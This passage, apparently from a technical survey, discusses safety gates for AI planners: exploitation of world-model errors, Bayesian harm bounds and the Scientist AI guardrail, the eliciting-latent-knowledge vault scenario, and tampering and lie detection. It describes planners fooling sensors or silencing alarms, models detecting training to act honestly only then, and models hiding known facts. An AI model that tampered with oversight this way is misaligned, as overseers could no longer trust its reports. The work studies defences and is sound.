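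The published version of the door task stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent make a new plan if the first one fails. Under those rules, success reached 88% without any repair. Planning again is a good remedy when the agent can try again after a failure, but a gate has to deal with plans whose failure prevents another attempt.

The same problem affects physical robots. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, trained a robot arm's policy inside a world model that generates video. One task was to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube because the world model's predictions there were inaccurate. Its success rate on the real arm still rose from 26.7% to 40.0%, so a policy can exploit a model's errors while also learning something useful from it. In a test on 50 examples of this task, the world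 model correctly labelled 78% as successes or failures.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying fault as hallucinated success. The generated video shows a robot arm grasping an object when the real arm would miss it, and training then rewards the policy for the movements that produced the false video. Errors also accumulate because the model generates each new stretch of video from its own earlier frames.

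### Penalising disagreement

One remedy is to train several world models and distrust plans on which they disagree. Models that have learned from the same data tend to agree where there was plenty of it and to diverge elsewhere. MOPO, a reinforcement-learning method from 2020, replaces the predicted reward *r* at each step with

*r* − λ*u*,

where *u* is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets how cautious the planner should be. MOReL, from the same year, is more drastic. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, it treats highly uncertain transitions as leading to a state that the agent can never leave.

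In the following made-up example, five models score three plans. The penalty is one standard deviation of the five scores.

| Plan | Scores from five models | Average | Average minus penalty | Lowest score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69, 70, 71, 72, 73 | 71 | 69.6 | 69 | 70 |
| B | 40, 60, 95, 105, 110 | 82 | 54.7 | 40 | 45 |
| C | 99, 100, 100, 100, 101 | 100 | 99.4 | 99 | 10 |

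A planner that goes by the average picks B over A, and the penalty correctly changes its choice to A. But the penalty is based on disagreement, which shows where the models have learned different things, not necessarily where they are wrong. It does nothing about C, because all five models make the same mistake there.

Tian and colleagues tried this remedy on the door task with five predictors. It raised success from 39% to 61%, whereas correcting the data raised it to 82%. The extra predictors probably learned from the same faulty positions, in which case they would have shared much of the error.

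Their own remedy did better. They trained a small network to estimate how much action it would take to get from one predicted state to the next. The planner then penalised plans whose actions didn't match the estimate. On the door task, the plans that exploited model errors used more action than their predicted movement required, so they received large penalties, and success rose to 76%. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. But on some tasks where exploitation was rare, it lowered success, from 67% to 52% in one case and from 100% to 92% in another.

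Ensembles take more compute because they require training and running several models. Any penalty for uncertainty also steers the planner away from unfamiliar plans that would have worked, and choosing a good λ requires some knowledge of how wrong the models are.

### Planning for the worst model

Robust planning scores plans the way the gate for the village pump assessed risks, by the worst result that any model in a set predicts. If *U* is the set of models, and *J*_M(π) is the score of policy π in model *M*, the planner looks for the policy with the highest value of

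min *J*_M(π) over all *M* in *U*.

In the example, this rule also ranks A above B and also wrongly chooses C. The difference is that engineers can include in the set every model consistent with what they know, instead of only a few trained networks. If the real world is in the set, every policy's real score is at least as high as its computed score, so a planner can't find an exception however long it searches.

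Getting a set that covers every plan takes some care. In the warehouse example, 1,000 recorded trips gave the collision risk of one aisle to within 0.051, with 99% confidence. If the warehouse has 1,000 such routes and engineers calculate a separate 99% range for each, an average of up to ten ranges could be wrong. A planner that prefers routes with a low estimated risk will tend to find the ones where the risk is underestimated. To be 99% confident that all 1,000 ranges are right, the engineers need 99.999% confidence in each. By the same inequality, this widens the margin from 0.051 to 0.078, a fairly modest increase for a limit that still holds after the planner has chosen a route.

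The main drawbacks of planning against the worst model in a set are that a wide set rules out useful plans and that finding the worst model for each policy takes extra computation. If no model in the set matches the real world, the planner may again pick a plan that looks good because of something the models leave out.

### Retraining on the exploits

Developers can also let the planner find the model's errors, observe what really happens, and train the model on the results. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested repeating this cycle for harder tasks, although a single round was enough for theirs. Liu and colleagues ran it on their robot arm. They recorded the first policy's real attempts, including the failures, retrained the world model on them, and trained a new policy in the improved model. Success rose from 40.0% to 53.3% at pushing the cube and from 36.7% to 50.0% at placing a cup on a plate.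 These figures are rough because there were only 30 physical trials per task.

Jiang and colleagues started with a policy trained on one demonstration per task. They trained a world model on 1,500 recorded attempts, then corrected it with another 1,000 from the changed policy. Average success on a set of simulated tasks rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, compared with 50.9% for an earlier method that used the same amount of data but trained in a fixed world model. Success rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on one real robot arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a second, less precise one. They also changed several other things, so retraining the world model accounts for only part of the improvement.

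The computing requirements are moderate. Liu and colleagues needed about four hours on eight high-end graphics processors to adapt the world model to a task, and 25 to 35 hours to train the policy. A more serious drawback is that somebody has to carry out the exploits to learn that they fail. That is acceptable when a failure only misplaces a cube, but a gate is supposed to prevent even the first harmful attempt. Each new model can also have new errors, so one successful round doesn't show that the next planner will find none to exploit.

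In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) try to find some of the errors earlier. They alter recordings of expert behaviour in the direction that most worsens the world model's predictions, then train the model on the altered versions. They also train it on trajectories from the planner itself.

### Searching less

Long searches find more errors, so developers can also limit the search. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes keeping the imagined future short and the policy close to the robot's initial policy. Jiang and colleagues start many of their simulated attempts just before a critical moment, such as a grasp that previously failed, so that fewer errors build up before it. *CriticJEPA* (2026) argues that world models are better at judging plans than at serving as optimisation targets. It has the model evaluate proposed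 plans and uses extra computation only for short corrections to them.

These limits also rule out some good plans. On the door task, stopping the search at its best round gave 56% success, better than searching to the end but well below the 76% that Tian and colleagues reached with their check.

A gate can similarly limit how many proposals a planner may submit. In the example with six bad plans, a planner that could compare only ten approved plans would choose an unsafe one 1.5% of the time, versus 82% for a planner that could compare 1,000. But this works only if the planner can't search elsewhere first. A planner with its own copy of the world model, or one that has learned from thousands of earlier refusals what the gate accepts, could find one of the six bad plans before submitting anything.

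## A harm limit computed from many possible world models

Planning for the worst model in a set gives every model the same influence, however unlikely it is. A gate can avoid this by tracking how plausible each model is. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out when such a gate can limit the real probability of harm when the true model is unknown. The gate starts with a probability for each candidate model and updates these probabilities as observations arrive. For each proposed action, it combines the models' predictions into one estimate of harm and refuses the action if the estimate exceeds a fixed limit.

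### Three models of a reactor

Suppose the planner runs a chemical reactor and proposes to heat it by another five degrees. Harm means a toxic gas leak, and the limit on its probability is 0.02. The gate has three world models.

| World model | Probability that it is true | Predicted probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| The cooling system works normally | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Deposits partly block the cooling pipes | 0.09 | 0.05 |
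| A second, violent reaction starts | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The simplest estimate is the average, weighted by the models' probabilities:

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0144.

The average is below the limit of 0.02, so the gate approves the action. Using the average is sensible for someone who trusts the three probabilities and faces many unrelated decisions of this kind. But only one of the models correctly describes this reactor. If the pipes are partly blocked, the real risk is 0.05, two and a half times the limit.

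A more cautious gate ignores the models that fall below some cut-off and uses the worst prediction among the rest. With a cut-off of 0.05, the first two models remain and the estimate is 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.005, all three remain and the estimate is 0.9. The gate refuses the action in both cases, but if the limit were 0.1, it would approve the action with the first cut-off and refuse it with the second.

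Bengio and colleagues compare the models to a committee of experts, one of whom has the right theory. A vote gives the wrong answer if that expert is in the minority. The most pessimistic expert's estimate of harm is at least as high as the right one, but it may be far too high, so the committee needs a way to discount experts whose theories fit the evidence badly.

### The result for independent data

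Let τ be a world model, τ\* the true one, *D* the observations so far, *H* the event of harm, and *x* the situation together with the proposed action. Each model starts with a prior probability P(τ). Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior probability, which takes the observations into account:

P(τ | *D*) ∝ P(τ) × P(*D* | τ).

The last factor is how probable the model made the observations, so models that predicted them well gain weight.

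The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that the candidate models form a finite or countable list, that no two of them give identical predictions, and that the true model is on the list with a prior probability above zero. Under these assumptions, the posterior probability of the true model approaches 1 as data accumulates.

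For each proposal, the gate picks the model τ′ with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After some finite number of observations, it is always the case that

P(*H* | *x*, τ\*, *D*) ≤ P(*H* | *x*, τ′, *D*),

so the chosen model never understates the real risk. The proof is short. Write *w* for a model's posterior and *h* for the harm it predicts. Once the true model has the highest posterior, *w*(τ\*)*h*(τ′) is at least *w*(τ′)*h*(τ′). That in turn is at least *w*(τ\*)*h*(τ\*), because τ′ has the highest product. Dividing by *w*(τ\*) gives the result.

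In the reactor example the products are 0.0009, 0.0045 and 0.009, so this rule picks the violent reaction and estimates the risk at 0.9. The rule can therefore be very cautious while there are few observations. The theorem also doesn't give the number of observations needed, so an operator can't tell from it alone when the protection begins.

### Data that depend on earlier actions

A planner at work doesn't produce independent data, because what it learns affects what it does next, and the outcomes of actions the gate refuses are never observed. The second result doesn't assume independence, but it still requires a countable list of models that includes the true one.

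If the observations are not independent, the posterior of the true model may never approach 1. But it is unlikely to fall very far, because the true model rarely generates observations that count heavily against it. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this posterior never drops below δ times the model's prior. They compare 1 divided by the posterior to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Such a share has at most a one in twenty chance of ever rising twentyfold, because otherwise a buyer could expect to make money by waiting for the rise.

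If the three reactor models each start with a prior probability of one third, and the model that predicts a violent reaction is the true one, there is at most a 3% chance that its posterior probability will ever fall to 0.01 or below.

The gate ranks the models from most to least probable. It keeps a model if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that model and all those ranked above it. For the reactor, α = 0.05 and α = 0.005 keep the same models as the simple cut-offs did. The theorem states that if

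α < δ × P(τ\*),

then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(*H* | *x*, τ\*, *D*) ≤ the highest P(*H* | *x*, τ, *D*) among the models kept,

at every step and for every *x*. With equal priors of one third, α = 0.05 gives a confidence of just under 85%, and α = 0.005 gives just under 98.5%.

As in robust planning, if the true world model stays among the models kept, the bound on harm holds for every action the planner could propose, so a longer search doesn't weaken it.

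A longer list of candidate models is more likely to include the true one, but it also lowers that model's prior, which makes the gate more cautious. With a million equally likely candidates and a confidence of 99%, α has to be below one in a hundred million. The gate then keeps models with almost no support, and one of them will often predict disaster.

More data can make a pessimistic model less probable only where its predictions differ from those of the other models. If the normal and violent models of the reactor agree about everything below the proposed temperature, years of ordinary operation leave their relative probabilities at 90 to 1, and a gate with α = 0.005 never allows the test that would distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions, which would supply the missing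 evidence.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated bandit, a slot machine with several arms that pay out differently. Each of its ten arms has ten features, which are either present or absent. A hidden list determines which features are worth a point. Pulling an arm gives a reward equal to its points plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the planner favours arms with high expected rewards. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a separate world model, and all start out equally likely.

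The machine explodes if a single payment exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at roughly the average payment of the best arm. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous. An episode ends after 25 pulls, after an explosion, or when the gate blocks every arm.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each gate at several harm limits:

- A gate that knew the true model had almost no explosions at low limits. At a limit of 0.1 it had many, because 25 pulls with a 0.1 risk each would end in an explosion 93% of the time. The warehouse robot's twenty junctions had the same problem.
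- A gate that used the average had no explosions at low limits. At higher ones it had frequent explosions and generally earned less than the gate that knew the truth.
- The gate for dependent data varied with α. Near 1, it rarely refused anything and explosions were common. Near 0, it refused almost all actions, even at the higher limits, so there were few explosions and little reward. In between, it did about as well as the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.
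- The gate for independent data, whose assumptions the experiment violates, was about as cautious as the previous gate with a low α.

The paper reports explosions and rewards, but not how many of the refused actions were safe. The "almost all actions" that were refused must include many safe ones, because the gate that used the true world model allowed higher rewards with hardly any explosions.

The theorem gives a useful guarantee only at the most cautious settings of α, which did not include the ones that performed reasonably well. Each model's prior is 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005.

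In a separate test without refusals or explosions, the researchers checked how often the dependent-data estimate was at least as high as the real risk. At large values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But the estimate was usually too low for arms with a real risk of 0.5. The good overall result came from the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

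### When the true model is missing

Both theorems require the true model to be on the list, which is a strong requirement for anything more complicated than a simulated slot machine. The paper's appendix gives an example of what can happen when it isn't, in which a coin is fair but the gate considers only two models, one with a 60% chance of heads and one with a 40% chance. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 1.5, and each extra tail divides them by 1.5. A lead of 12 heads or tails is enough for the gate to assign more than 99% probability to a wrong model, and after 400 tosses a lead that large is more likely than not. With enough further tosses, the gate will assign the same high probability to the other model, and it will keep switching between the two forever.

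A high posterior therefore shows only that a model is more probable than the others on the list. If the real danger is a corroded valve that none of the three reactor models includes, the gate may assign a probability near 1 to the cooling working normally.

The gate also needs reliable evidence about harm. As long as a leak alarm works, a model that predicts real leaks and a model that predicts only the alarm's reports will fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues note that a small enough α will probably keep both models. The gate could then refuse the first attempt to tamper with the alarm, if the model that predicts real leaks counts tampering as harm.

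### Scientist AI as a guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much larger system of this kind, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to any question. The system has no goals of its own and keeps no memory between questions. Its designers want it to help with research and to check the actions of AI agents that other people have built.

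Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and proposes to delete a folder of old invoices, but a rule forbids destroying records the company needs. The guardrail first generates plausible readings of the rule. "Needs" might mean records in daily use, or it might include records a tax inspector could ask for. The guardrail then estimates the probability that the deletion breaks the rule on at least one plausible reading. If this probability is above the limit, the guardrail blocks the deletion, and a simpler AI with narrower powers may take over as a backup. The guardrail also rejects questions about situations that are practically impossible, because the probability of harm given an impossible event is undefined and any answer would count as correct.

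In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would fine-tune an existing language model to produce short explanations and estimates of risk. In the long term, they want to train a new system from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may also have picked up human goals.

They require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so that the agent can't easily outwit it. Gates with certificates are very different. There, a tiny program can check the work of a much more capable one because the work comes with a short proof that it is right, which an estimate of risk lacks.

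### What has to be trusted in a neural estimator

A program can compute the posterior exactly for three models or for 1,024, but not for every theory that people could write down in words, mathematics or code. Scientist AI would therefore use a neural network to approximate the posterior. The agent's network can stay opaque, but the gate would then contain a neural network too.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for trusting that network on how the network is trained. The argument doesn't require anyone to read the network's weights, but it depends on several other conditions.

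The network has to answer the question itself, not predict what people would say, so the training data must be relabelled to distinguish "someone wrote that the valve is safe" from "the valve is safe". Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else counts as a claim someone made. The paper sets out requirements for this relabelling but has no finished algorithm.

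The network's probabilities also have to be close to the correct posterior. Each question has one correct answer given the prior and the data, so training has a definite target, and more computing power should bring the network closer to it. But the accuracy result is about how often the network is badly wrong, and Bengio and colleagues accept that after any finite amount of training there may be rare questions on which it is overconfident. A planner that searches may find exactly those questions. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem, and the 2026 safety argument excludes adversarial questions.

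Finally, the network's errors mustn't combine to hide a harmful plan. Training never rewards the network for what happens in the world after it gives an answer, a property the paper calls consequence invariance. Nothing in training therefore pushes the network towards errors that serve a goal. The central theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous network) ≤ *C* × *R*.

To define *R*, the researchers group randomly initialised networks by how well they fit the training objective, and take the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million. The researchers argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates, and that *C* is modest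 because nothing in training favours them. They acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once the limit on *C* is granted, so the case depends on those two arguments.

"Dangerous" here is relative to the ideal posterior. If the data contain no sign of the corroded valve, even a perfect network will miss it, and this isn't a failure under the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

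The 2026 guardrail compares the network's overall estimate of harm with and without the proposed output, instead of using the worst plausible model. It refuses the output if the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated probability) rise by a set amount or more. If the reactor had a 0.1% risk of a leak without the extra heating and the average of 1.44% with it, the log-odds would rise by about 2.7. A rise from 50% to 60% would add only 0.4. This measure is sensitive to small increases in the risk of rare disasters, but it relies on an average, so the earlier theorem about the most cautious model doesn't cover it.

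People could test the network without understanding its internals. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether its answers stay the same when a question is rephrased or translated, and whether it treats contradictory statements as incompatible. For harder estimates, the network would also write explanatory sentences and use their probabilities to calculate the result, so an auditor could read part of the reasoning. The researchers concede that the network might still encode beliefs that it can't express in words.

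### LawZero's progress

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that it had $30 million in initial funding and just over a dozen researchers. Bengio said he wanted to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

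By mid-2026 LawZero had more than 25 researchers and hoped to have about 70 by the end of the year. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate the core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, said researchers were still building the system.

Besides the safety argument, LawZero has published a non-technical overview of the design and an experiment on existing language models. Researchers switched off some of a model's internal signals, or added noise to them, while it processed one sentence of a text, and then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters identified the sentence easily, often without a mistake. Developers sometimes switch off signals this way during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use the effect to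 detect that it is being trained. A model that could do this might give honest estimates only during training.

### Criticisms

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions the requirement that the guardrail match the agent's intelligence. If a trustworthy system is just as capable and costs about as much to run, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. Bengio and colleagues answer in the 2025 proposal that companies may build agents anyway, and then something has to check them. That is a fair reason to want a guardrail, but a company would still have to pay for two very capable systems to get the work of one.

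The same critique applies theorems about filters, which imply that Scientist AI couldn't reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful agent. This limitation matters less for a gate that checks actions and refuses any action it can't assess, though such a gate would refuse a lot more.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a more general limit. For a language model that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem doesn't give an error rate for guards in practice, and Bengio never claimed that his gates would pass every safe action.

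The paper adds that a guard's refusals can create risk. The 2026 Scientist AI guardrail assumes withholding an output is the conservative choice, and its designers say settings where it isn't need a separate analysis. If the reactor's planner proposed opening a relief valve as the pressure rose, a guard that was unsure about the valve could cause the leak by refusing.

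## A thought experiment: plans that fool the sensors

The reactor's gate relied on an alarm to detect leaks, and a planner could silence the alarm. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this weakness with a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and many locks, motors and other devices. People can't coordinate these devices well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI planner searches through sequences of actions. For each sequence, a learned model predicts what the camera will record, and people approve the plan if the predicted video shows the diamond in its place.

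In this setup, an opaque planner's plans are checked using a learned world model and a specification about pictures. Some plans that lose the diamond still pass the check.

### A correct prediction of a false picture

Suppose a robber is coming tonight and the planner compares three plans.

| Plan | Where the diamond ends up | Predicted video | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the inner door | On the pedestal | Diamond on the pedestal | Approve |
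| Do nothing | In the robber's bag | Empty pedestal | Refuse |
| Hold a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera | In the robber's bag | Diamond on the pedestal | Approve |

All three predictions are correct. The camera really will show a diamond under the third plan, the verifier applies the rule properly, and the vault carries out the approved actions. The condition that fails is specification coverage, because the harm is losing the diamond and the specification forbids only videos without one. A rule about pictures protects the diamond only if

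{situations where the picture looks right} ⊆ {situations where the diamond is there},

and the photograph creates a situation that belongs to the first set and not the second.

The vanishing fireballs in *Doom* came from prediction errors that a better model would have removed. In this thought experiment, a better model makes the problem worse because it can predict more accurately which forgeries will look convincing. Training several models and distrusting plans on which they disagree doesn't help either, because they would all correctly predict the same video.

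Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* points out that a search for good-looking outcomes may select tampering whenever tampering is easier than success. Extra sensors make tampering harder. A scale under the pedestal would catch the photograph, but not a photograph plus a stone of the right weight. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but doubt this would work against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They would also prefer that people not have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

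### A specification about the diamond itself

The obvious fix is to require that the diamond stay in the vault, whatever the camera shows. The world model then needs a variable for the diamond's location, and this variable must match the real location under every plan the gate might approve.

A network trained to predict video has no variable with that label. It probably contains the information somewhere, because it could hardly predict the photograph's effect without representing the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output, called a reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on cases simple enough that they could be sure of the answer.

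Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The *direct translator* finds the relevant part of the network's internal state and expresses it in human terms. For example, if the network represents what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from only the actions and the predicted video. Both give the right answer in the simple cases, but for the photograph plan, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes.

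Mistakes in the training data favour the simulator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 cases because the video fooled them, the simulator can reproduce their mistakes and score 100%, while a perfect translator scores 99.5%. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, since the problem is hard enough without mistakes.

### Proposed solutions and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues tested each training method they proposed by looking for any plausible situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. One such situation was enough to reject the method. They also required that each method use only a little more computing power than training the predictor alone.

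| Proposal | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| People operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results themselves | They know about tricks that an onlooker would miss | The reporter simulates a more thorough onlooker, who still misses tricks beyond human knowledge |
| AI assistants help people to do science faster | People can then label more sophisticated plans correctly | Training a network may produce knowledge more cheaply than science can |
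| Prefer simple reporters | A simulator has to contain a whole human view of the world | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complicated still |
| Prefer fast reporters | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Working out what people would believe may be quicker |
| Prefer reporters that use early stages of the prediction | A simulator needs the finished video | What people will believe may be clear before what really happens |
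| Penalise inconsistent answers across cases | A simulator treats each case separately | A reporter may learn to pass the consistency checks |

In the counterexample about early stages, a robber first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, he may or may not steal anything, but people will certainly believe that the diamond is safe. A reporter under pressure to answer early can stop at that point and answer that the diamond is safe.

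In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the thought experiment, offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals and 32 prizes, with a total of $274,000 paid out, including honourable mentions. To win, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples published so far, and the judges had new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

One winning idea involved a robber who blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the undisturbed room. The robber raises the screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter and so on, until it goes up between two frames. An onlooker's conclusion then switches from "stolen" to "safe", although the events have barely changed. Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. But the predictor might represent the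 world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then change its state only slightly but greatly change what the state describes, so an honest reporter's answer would have to change sharply too.

None of these counterexamples shows that a method would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues thought that several of the methods gave honest reporters a real advantage, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. The worst-case standard is still reasonable for a gate, because a planner that compares many plans may well find the few on which the reporter is wrong.

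### Whether the model has a variable for the diamond

A more ambitious proposal is to search for the change to people's view of the world that would let them predict best, then have them label cases using the improved view. The counterexample is *ontology mismatch*, in which the best predictive model has no variable for the diamond, perhaps because it describes only atoms or uses patterns that no person would recognise as concepts.

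Good predictions can't rule this out. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that different sets of hidden variables can fit the same observations equally well. Suppose *d* is 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it isn't, and *c* is 1 if someone has tampered with the camera and 0 otherwise. A network could store these two mixtures instead:

*u* = *d* + *c* and *v* = *d* − *c*.

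No information is missing, because *d* can be recovered as (*u* + *v*) ÷ 2, so the network can predict just as well. But *u* is 1 when the diamond is safe and the camera is accurate, and also when the diamond is gone and the camera shows a fake. A gate that treated *u* as the diamond's state would approve the photograph plan.

*DSReg* (2026) presents a training method for separating such mixtures. An earlier method, LeJEPA, recovers the world's hidden variables only up to a linear transformation, even when they follow the bell-shaped distribution it requires, so it can still produce mixtures like *u* and *v*. DSReg recovers the individual variables but not their order or sign, so people would still have to work out which variable represents the diamond and whether a positive value means it is present. The proof that DSReg recovers the variables also depends on assumptions about them, which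 a planner's unusual plans may break.

Some evidence suggests that networks and people tend to arrive at similar concepts. *Natural Latents* (2025), a paper on when concepts can be translated between different models of the world, notes that researchers have found many recognisable concepts inside networks and have successfully merged parts of different networks. This makes it more likely that a good predictor has something like a diamond variable in ordinary situations, but a gate needs the variable to stay accurate even when somebody forges the evidence.

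So if the world model is learned and opaque, someone still has to understand a neural network, now the world model instead of the planner. This change does help, because a question about an object in a vault is easier to state than one about the planner's intentions, and one reliable reporter could serve every planner that uses the gate. But researchers would need much the same tools to read the world model as to read the planner.

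### Experiments on tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the thought experiment into four sets of test data in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. One set contains short programs in which the vault is a list holding a diamond object. Code for a robber and a protector changes the list, and three measurements then report the contents' shine, hardness and printed description. In one example, the protector's code rigs the shine and description measurements, and the robber's code then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock.

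The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to separate cases where all the measurements were truly positive from cases where tampering had made them so. They had correct labels only for a trusted set of simple cases without tampering. The scores in the table show how well the models predicted whether all the measurements would be positive, where 0.5 again means no better than guessing.

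| Test data | Training examples | Prediction score | Detecting tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 0.93 | Four techniques beat simple methods |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | 3,825 | 0.91 | Three techniques beat simple methods, but remained far from perfect |
| Edits to a text under set conditions | 5,313 | 0.75 | Two techniques beat simple methods |
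| Correctness of a program that passes its tests | 113,560 | 0.80 | No technique beat simple methods |

The paper is inconsistent about how well the four techniques performed on the diamond data. According to its summary, they came close to a detector trained on the true answers, but according to its discussion of the results, they fell well short of one.

The technique that did best on the stories looks for traces of tampering. Researchers train it on cases where the measurements contradict each other, as they would if a robber covered the camera but forgot the scale. This training requires examples of failed tampering, and the data on text edits and programs had no clear traces of it. The experiments also used fixed examples that nobody had optimised to evade detection, so they are little evidence of how well the technique would work against a planner that searches for plans the detector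 will miss.

The Alignment Research Center's next proposal, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, suggests learning the normal reason why a model predicts a diamond on camera, and raising an alarm when it predicts the same picture for a different reason. This would require neither a reporter nor locating the variable that represents the diamond. However, a legitimate but new way of protecting the diamond may also count as a different reason, so the alarm could go off whenever the planner does something clever.

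Early results for such detectors were good. EleutherAI, a research group, trained language models to answer accurately when a prompt began with the name Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with Bob. A simple detector distinguished the two behaviours with an average score of 0.95. Johnston and colleagues (2025) then tried a wide variety of detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks, and the researchers recommend them at most for low-stakes settings.

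Other recent work tries to recover specific facts. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. Many of their techniques helped an auditor guess the fact. The best ones supplied the opening words of a response and let the model complete it, which requires no access to the network's internals. These techniques can't be used on a video predictor unless someone has already connected its internal state to language.

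*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) tests a method that reads a model's internal activity. The method uses questions the model answered correctly to find a pattern of activity that distinguishes the right option from the wrong ones, then checks for that pattern when the model is instructed to answer falsely. Across eight models, it identified the right answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy was only 28% to 40% on questions that the models also got wrong when answering honestly. When Dingeto added the pattern to a wrong option, one model chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random patterns, so the pattern does influence the answers.

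This is progress on reading what a network represents, but it doesn't yet solve the vault problem. Dingeto's method learns from questions with known answers, but a gate would have to rely on it for plans whose effects nobody can check. The first reporter failed at the same step from easy cases to hard ones. Dingeto also warns that a model trained to hide the pattern can defeat the method. A world model may never be trained that way, but a planner searching for plans that the gate approves would put similar pressure on the method.

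### A world model that people have written

If people write the world model, they can include a variable for the diamond and define what it means, so nobody has to find one inside a neural network. But they may not be able to foresee the effects of plans that they could never have devised.

Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that uses a little-known property of transistors to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. Suppose a plan switches the vault's ventilation motors on and off in a pattern that corrupts the memory of the lock's controller, and the door opens. In the written model, the motors have no effect on the lock, so the verifier finds the diamond safe in every outcome and approves the plan. The specification now refers to the diamond itself, but the model's variable for the diamond no longer matches the real one because the model omits the motors'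 effect on the lock.

A planner that uses only the written model would find this pattern by accident, if at all, because the pattern achieves nothing in that model. A planner with its own learned model of electronics could find it deliberately, and the written model would then have to cover effects that its writers haven't discovered.

The people who write the world model can protect against some effects without understanding them. If the model allows for the lock to fail whenever a motor switches more than once a minute, the gate will refuse rapid switching. If it allows for any device to fail after any unfamiliar command, the gate will approve only plans made of familiar commands. Engineers could test all such plans in advance if there were few enough. With ten commands there are 100,000 sequences of five, and at five minutes each, testing them all would take nearly a year. With twenty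 commands it would take about 30 years. A small set of commands is therefore much safer, but the vault needed an AI planner because people couldn't find good enough combinations themselves.

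## Formally verified software and the bugs that remained

The vault's written model failed because it left out an effect that motors can have on a computer's memory. Programs are easier to model than vaults because people designed the processor's instructions and documented what each one does. Engineers have therefore spent decades checking software from authors they don't trust, and they have learned a lot about where proofs fail.

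### A program that carries its own proof

In 1997 Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described how a computer can safely run a program from a stranger. A digital signature shows who produced a program, but even trusted people make mistakes. In Necula's design the author has to send a proof along with the program:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It states which operations a program may perform, what the program can assume when it starts and what must be true when it finishes.
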